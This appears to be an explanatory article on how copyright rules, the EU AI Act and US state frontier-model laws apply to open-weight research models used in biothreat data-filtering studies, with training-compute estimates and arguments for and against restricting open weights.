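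Researchers can still get most of the Pile's text. In *No longer downloadable (and solution!)*, the Hugging Face user monology posted a backup of the whole Pile and then a reduced version. According to Hugging Face's *Pile Uncopyrighted* page, the reduced version leaves out Books3, a second book collection, two sets of subtitles and a collection of web pages linked from Reddit. These five sources made up about a quarter of the original Pile's training mix. The name "uncopyrighted" is misleading, because the reduced version still includes a large sample of ordinary web pages, most of which are under copyright.

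A corpus can remain available to researchers at institutions that saved it early, while others have to rely on unofficial copies. *The Pile*, a page from the University of Washington's computing service, Hyak, lists a copy that has been on one of its clusters since October 2023 and the reduced version, which was added to another cluster in September 2025.

The reduced Pile keeps the biomedical papers, so it would still suit a new experiment on biology. But the original Pythia couldn't serve as the unfiltered model in the comparison, so the researchers would also have to train a new baseline on the reduced Pile.

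Newer web corpora such as DCLM could have the same problem, since their makers don't own the pages. Anyone planning a multi-year series of experiments should save an exact copy of the corpus at the start, if the law allows it. Otherwise, a takedown between two training runs would act as a second, unintended filter.

### Openly licensed replacements

EleutherAI built the Common Pile using only text that it has permission to share. *The Common Pile v0.1* describes the dataset, which contains 8 terabytes of text and took two years to build with partners including Ai2 and Hugging Face. EleutherAI also trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it, both called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion.

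The Comma models, which were trained on openly licensed text, scored about as well as Meta's first two generations of Llama models of the same size, which used similar amounts of computation. They did relatively well on academic knowledge and code, but worse on some tests of everyday common sense, probably because openly licensed text includes few personal blogs and hobby sites.

The amount of text is a bigger limitation. The longer Comma run had to repeat much of its data, while Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens without the same licensing restriction. Llama 2 is also an old baseline, and the gap between Comma and current models is much wider. Common Pile would be enough for another experiment on the scale of Deep Ignorance, but it looks too small for a competitive model with tens of billions of parameters.

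An openly licensed corpus could need more biothreat filtering than ordinary web text. Common Pile contains a lot of scientific literature because many research funders require open licences, and scientific papers made up most of what the Deep Ignorance filter removed from its annealing data. This makes Common Pile a good test bed for filtering. Researchers would have no copyright reason to withhold the documents they removed, though they would still have a security reason.

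### Copyright and data summaries in the EU

European copyright law is more permissive about training on text than about redistributing it. Under a 2019 directive, research organisations may copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them. Companies may do so too, unless the copyright holder has opted out. Neither rule generally allows posting the resulting corpus online. A European university could therefore run a filtering experiment legally but be unable to publish the data that others need to repeat it.

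In June 2025 a US federal judge ruled that Anthropic's use of books to train Claude was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. The ruling is little reassurance for people who host public corpora, since the purpose of hosting them is to distribute copies.

The EU's AI Act adds two duties for developers of general-purpose models, a category that the European Commission defines partly by the amount of computation used in training. Since 2 August 2025 they have had to:

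- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to recognise and respect opt-outs
- publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training, following an official template

The EU AI Act exempts developers who release their models under a free and open-source licence from some of its documentation requirements, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models.

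A developer with a fully open stack can write the summary easily because the details are already public, but publishing the corpus also makes it easy for copyright holders to find their own work in it. A developer that keeps its corpus private only has to describe it. Under the template, it has to name large public datasets and the main websites it scraped, but not individual documents. Small companies can give a shorter list.

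Readers couldn't check a biothreat filter from the summary alone. The template has developers describe in general terms how they removed illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material. Virology papers are normally legal, so a developer could delete thousands of them, or keep them all, without having to mention it in that part of the summary.

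## Would rules aimed at frontier model weights reach these research models?

Existing rules mostly don't apply to these research models. The laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed for "frontier" models apply only above 10²⁶ FLOP of training computation. That is about 85 times as much as Ai2 used to pretrain its largest model, and over 3,000 times as much as one Deep Ignorance run. The EU's AI Act has a much lower threshold and probably covers the main Olmo 3 models, but it imposes few requirements on them. None of these laws bans publishing weights. A future ban on open weights could harm this research more, partly by taking away the larger models that researchers use as tools and experiment on.

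### Estimating training computation

The formula used earlier for the protein models, *C* ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens, also appears in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The 6 comes from the work done on each token. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more. For the largest Pythia model, this gives

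6 × (12 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.2 × 10²² FLOP.

The same formula gives 2.3 × 10²² operations for a Deep Ignorance model, but O'Brien and colleagues report 3.14 × 10²². They measured about 8.32 operations per parameter and token, mainly because their training program saved memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them when needed. The Commission lets developers leave this recalculation out of their estimates, so both figures are defensible, even though the higher is nearly 40% above the lower. That difference could decide whether a model close to a legal threshold is covered, but Deep Ignorance is under all the current thresholds by either count.

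The table uses the higher figure for Deep Ignorance and the formula for the rest. The Olmo 3 figures assume the full 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining plus the later stages, so they may be slightly too high.

| Model | Training computation (FLOP) | Compared with 10²³ | Compared with 10²⁵ | Compared with 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model in the ESM-2 filtering study | 5.7 × 10²¹ | 18 times below | 1,800 times below | 18,000 times below |
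| Pythia 12B | 2.2 × 10²² | 4.6 times below | 460 times below | 4,600 times below |
| Deep Ignorance | 3.1 × 10²² | 3.2 times below | 320 times below | 3,200 times below |
| Largest Olmicro | 8.5 × 10²² | 1.2 times below | 120 times below | 1,200 times below |
| Olmo 3 7B | 2.5 × 10²³ | 2.5 times above | 39 times below | 390 times below |
| Olmo 3 32B | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 12 times above | 8.5 times below | 85 times below |

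These figures leave out fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which most of the laws count. For Olmo 3 32B, we can calculate an upper limit from the hardware. Ai2 used 1,024 H100 chips for about 56 days to train the model up to its first reasoning version. Running constantly at Nvidia's theoretical peak speed, which never happens, the chips would have performed 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations, half the EU's upper threshold and a twentieth of the American one.

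Training computation depends on the amount of training data as well as the size of the model. One of the Commission's examples has only 600 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as a Deep Ignorance model, but it trained on 36 trillion tokens and reached 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Anyone can calculate this figure for a fully open model because the token count is public, but outsiders can't calculate it for Kimi K3.1 Pro because Moonshot has not described its training data.

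Each H100 in the Deep Ignorance runs performed about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At that speed and $2 per chip-hour, reaching the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $100 million. Reaching the European thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²³ FLOP would cost about $10 million and $100,000, respectively. A university is unlikely to cross the American threshold by accident, but a well-funded academic project could cross the lowest European one.

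### The American state laws

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same definition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the signed Illinois law kept the threshold. The Illinois law and the amended New York act both take effect on 1 January 2027.

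All three laws also define a "large" frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had annual gross revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments. Smaller developers of frontier models have lighter duties. They must report serious safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and publish a short report with each new model, covering details such as its release date, languages and intended uses.

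The computation threshold, not the revenue test, exempts EleutherAI and Ai2 from these requirements. If a state lowered the threshold a thousandfold and changed nothing else, Olmo 3 would be covered, but Ai2 would have only the lighter duties while its revenue stayed under $500 million. Ai2 already publishes far more about its models than the short report requires.

New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out that SB 53 has no such exemption. For now, the exemption makes no practical difference to filtering research. If the threshold fell, it would help a New York university but not EleutherAI or Ai2.

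According to a client alert on JD Supra, the original RAISE Act also covered smaller models distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million. But it applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models, so a research group doing distillation experiments would have been exempt anyway. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version leaves distilled models out.

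All three laws treat publishing weights as an ordinary kind of release. A developer "deploys" a model by making it available to others for use, modification or copying, which includes offering it for download. The developer then has to publish the required report, but even a company above the threshold can still give its model away. The risk-management plan must cover protecting weights from theft, but only *unreleased* weights.

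Filtering would not exempt a frontier model from these laws, but it could be relevant to the risk assessment. The definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with making or releasing a biological weapon. It excludes model output that people can find elsewhere in much the same form. The papers behind the WMDP-Bio test are all published, so a model that only repeated them would probably not meet the definition. The laws apply more to the expert guidance that O'Brien now worries about in AI agents than to the facts his filter removed.

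Federal regulation is even more limited. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes an executive order that sets up a voluntary scheme for frontier models and leaves the director of the National Security Agency to set the computation threshold that defines them. A low threshold could include research models, but their developers could decline to take part.

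### The lower European thresholds

The EU's AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models basic documentation duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have much heavier duties, including safety evaluations, incident reports and cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. It sets no compute threshold for general-purpose models, but the Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

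The Commission nearly set this figure low enough to include Deep Ignorance. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the original working paper proposed 10²² FLOP. Pythia 12B used about twice that much compute, and Deep Ignorance used two to three times as much, depending on how the compute is counted. The Commission explains in a footnote that several of its reference models below 10²³ came from academic groups and research nonprofits that trained them purely for research. It decided that such models did not represent what the Act should cover, and raised the threshold tenfold.

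That footnote explains the choice of number and does not exempt research models above it, including both main Olmo 3 models. The Act's rules apply to models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", but Ai2 could not safely argue that it is outside the Act because it is a nonprofit that gives its models away. The definition includes supply free of charge, and the Commission lists uploading a model to a public repository as an example of placing it on the market.

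If the Act does apply, the open-source exemption removes most of the compliance work. Ai2 would not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU. It would still have the copyright and data-summary duties. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, charge nothing, and let anyone use, change and redistribute the model. A developer that also publishes its training data gets no further exemption.

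The licence condition could mean more paperwork for researchers who restrict a model's use than for those who release it without conditions. For example, researchers worried about misuse might release an unfiltered biology model under a "research use only" licence, which the Commission says would disqualify them. However, the guidelines allow developers to check who is downloading a model, and to include narrow, proportionate terms against uses that seriously endanger public safety.

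People who modify someone else's model are also unlikely to be covered. The Commission usually treats them as the provider of a new model only if the modification used more than a third of the original training computation. Tice and colleagues used about a tenth when they gave the unfiltered Deep Ignorance checkpoint a new final phase of 50 billion tokens. Reversing a filter took under 1% in both the language and protein experiments, so this rule would not hinder an attacker either.

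The threshold for systemic risk is higher, but open projects could reach it. A model with 70 billion parameters, the size of the largest Apertus and LLM360 models, would cross 10²⁵ FLOP after about 24 trillion training tokens and lose the open-source exemption. Its developer could argue that the model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission suggests including details of data curation in the evidence. But the Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a model that does have the most advanced capabilities, so removing virology from the training data would be unlikely to get a generally powerful model out of the systemic-risk category.

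### Two American rules that no longer exist

The 10²⁶ figure is older than the state laws. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that it matches the one in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers of models above that level to tell the government about their training runs, security and safety tests. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

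The order had a much lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The largest model in the ESM-2 filtering study used one-eighteenth of that compute. The smaller Evo 2, at about 10²³ FLOP by the formula, would have been almost exactly at the threshold. The reasoning behind a separate threshold still seems sound, because specialised models can be useful in biology with far less training than a chatbot. Maiwald and colleagues note that biological models are usually open-weight and smaller than frontier systems, which makes them easier to train, share and modify, and that misusing them could help someone design dangerous new pathogens.

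The other rule, the US Commerce Department's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, was published in January 2025 and would have required licences to export the weights of some models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The rule would not have covered Pythia, OLMo or Deep Ignorance, which were trained with far fewer operations. It also exempted any model whose weights were already public, and closed models less powerful than the best open ones.

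### How a future rule could reach them

Lawmakers could lower the thresholds. Training methods and chips keep improving, so an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take less in a few years. In SB 53, California's legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation. As an illustration, if legislators cut the threshold to a third of its value every year, it would cover Olmo 3 32B in about four years and Deep Ignorance in a little over seven.

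Crowell & Moring report that only a handful of models now exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. A legislature that wants to regulate only the leading developers would therefore have to raise the threshold. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year so that the definition keeps applying to models at the frontier, and to consider comments from academics and the open-source community. The threshold is therefore unlikely to drop to the level of research models under this law, though a new law could have a different aim.

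A definition based on capability would be better targeted in principle. In the EU, the Commission can already designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The research models fall far short of that standard. But a rule specific to biology would need its own test, and the obvious tests are poor.

If a law banned the release of any model scoring above 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test, EleutherAI could have published its strongly filtered model but not its unfiltered one, which O'Brien and colleagues report scored 39.9% and 52.8% respectively. Other researchers would then have had no unfiltered model to compare with the filtered one. The law would also restrict models on the wrong basis, since three other models scored at least 50% on the same test without seeing the questions. A test of whether a model can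 guide a novice through real laboratory work would be much more relevant, and the research models would almost certainly fall below any sensible limit on it. Such a test would also be slow and expensive to run, which is one reason lawmakers use computation instead.

A government rule requiring every open-weight model to have a biothreat filter would create a similar problem. The rule would make it illegal to publish the unfiltered model in each matched pair, unless it exempted research controls or models weaker than those already available.

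The broadest option, restricting all open weights regardless of size, would cover every model in the table, including ones that EleutherAI trained years ago and that are worse than almost anything a person can download today. Its only real advantage is that it doesn't require measuring the models. It has little to recommend it as a biosecurity measure, since the smallest language models can't give useful help.

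Export licensing could affect open models too, because people in any country can download them. If China required developers to get a licence before publishing weights abroad, researchers elsewhere could keep using models they had already downloaded, including Kimi K3.1 Pro. New Chinese models could arrive later, or not at all if officials refused a licence.

### Banning release and banning training

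A ban on releasing weights would not have stopped the central Deep Ignorance experiment. O'Brien and colleagues started from random weights and could have trained all their models, compared the scores and published the paper without releasing the weights. Maiwald and colleagues did almost exactly that with their protein models.

The loss would have come later, when other groups wanted to attack, examine or retrain the models. Without EleutherAI's checkpoint, Tice and colleagues would have needed another 500-billion-token run. At $2 per chip-hour, that run would cost about $28,000, and every other group that wanted an unfiltered baseline would have to pay the same. Many would not bother, so mistakes in the original work would be more likely to go uncorrected.

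A ban on training would be far more serious, because nobody could make the filtered model. No law described here bans training. The closest is a New York filing requirement that bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. It covers training as well as release, but only for very large companies with very large models.

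A developer could also give approved researchers access to weights that it does not publish. The Illinois bill, as passed by the legislature before signature, allows for this by excluding models shared mainly for "researching, developing, or evaluating" from its definition of deployment. California and New York exclude sharing for development or evaluation but don't mention research. Supervised access would preserve most of the scientific value of a matched pair if the approval process were quick and open to critics. It would work less well for the unplanned reuse that made the Deep Ignorance models valuable.

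### Losing the larger open models

Researchers who filter pretraining data depend on open-weight models much bigger than the ones they train. For example, Llama 3.3 70B was used to build the Deep Ignorance filter. Meta says it trained the model on more than 15 trillion tokens, which works out to about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 200 times as much as a Deep Ignorance run. That is about a sixteenth of the American threshold and somewhat below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A limit on open weights at 10²⁶ FLOP would have allowed the model, while a limit at 10²⁴ would have blocked both it and Olmo 3 32B.

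A new ban would not remove the copies people already have. Researchers could keep using Llama 3.3 for years to label documents, since the work doesn't require the newest model. They could also pay for a closed model, as O'Brien and colleagues did for some tasks. Closed models may be hardest to use for biology, because they increasingly block questions about pathogens, and sorting dangerous documents from harmless ones means showing the model both. A company could make an exception for trusted researchers, but the research would then depend on that company's permission.

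Large open models would be harder to replace as test subjects. Outsiders can't afford to train models capable enough to be dangerous, but they can test safeguards on the ones that companies publish. If companies stopped publishing such models, outsiders would have only small ones to study, and the results might not carry over to larger ones.

Current state laws shouldn't prevent this work. California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train the model in question. A university that uses a few hundred chip-hours to fine-tune someone else's frontier model does not seem to meet that definition, even though the model itself meets the compute threshold.

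Other states may define frontier models differently. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would define a frontier model by 10²⁶ operations or a computing cost above $100 million. At today's prices, 10²⁶ operations cost about $100 million. The contract for all the Deep Ignorance pretraining was worth less than 0.5% of the $100 million threshold.

### The case for restricting open weights

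People who want to restrict open models because of biological risk start from the fact that nobody can recall published weights. A company that discovers a dangerous flaw in a closed model can fix it the same day, but the developer of an open model can do nothing about copies already on thousands of private computers. A single serious outbreak could also kill people in countries that had no say in the release.

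The filtering experiments strengthen this argument, because even filtering, the most durable safeguard that researchers have tested for open weights, can be reversed for less than $100 by an attacker with the right data. Maiwald and colleagues call protecting open-weight models an unsolved problem and warn that, without better safeguards, these models may keep spreading frontier capabilities within months of those capabilities first appearing. In 2025 Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make weapons. Later that year, O'Brien and colleagues estimated that open models usually lag closed ones by six to twelve months. At that pace, a capability that a company restricts to a closed model is likely to appear in freely downloadable models within about a year.

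On this view, developers should have to show that a safeguard works before they publish a highly capable model, because proof of harm would come too late. The argument is strong for the most capable models, but it depends on two things that remain uncertain: how much a model adds to what a determined person could do with published papers and a search engine, and whether restrictions in one country would have much effect while developers in another kept publishing.

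### The case against

Researchers who fear such rules can point out that most of the public evidence about filters exists because people were free to release models. Anthropic and Moonshot have reported results for their own filters, but outsiders can't check them. If only large companies could train and examine capable models, the public would have to trust those companies about which safeguards work. O'Brien and colleagues list transparency, research and a wider distribution of power as the distinctive benefits of open models.

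Existing open-weight models will stay in circulation whatever lawmakers do now, and some developers would probably ignore a new ban, so the world will need better safeguards for open weights even if lawmakers pass one. A rule that made those safeguards harder to study would leave everyone with today's weak ones. Small nonprofits would suffer most, even under a rule that did not quite apply to them, because a group with no lawyers may decide not to release a model if it can't tell whether it is allowed to.

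At least for language models, the two sides have less reason to disagree than it seems. Supporters of restrictions worry about models at or near the frontier. Those models use hundreds or thousands of times more training computation than the models in filtering experiments, which are also weaker than models anyone can already download. A rule with a high computation threshold and an exemption for models less capable than those already public would leave the research unrestricted and give up almost no security. The abandoned American export rule had both features.

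Biological models are a harder case because a computation threshold high enough to exempt language-model research would also exempt every protein model in the ESM-2 study, and a small model trained on the right data might be more useful to an attacker than a large chatbot. A restriction on biological models that improved security could also stop researchers from sharing the models they need to test safeguards. Controls on new pathogen data might avoid some of that conflict, because they would cover the few experiments that use the most dangerous measurements and leave researchers free to share most small models.
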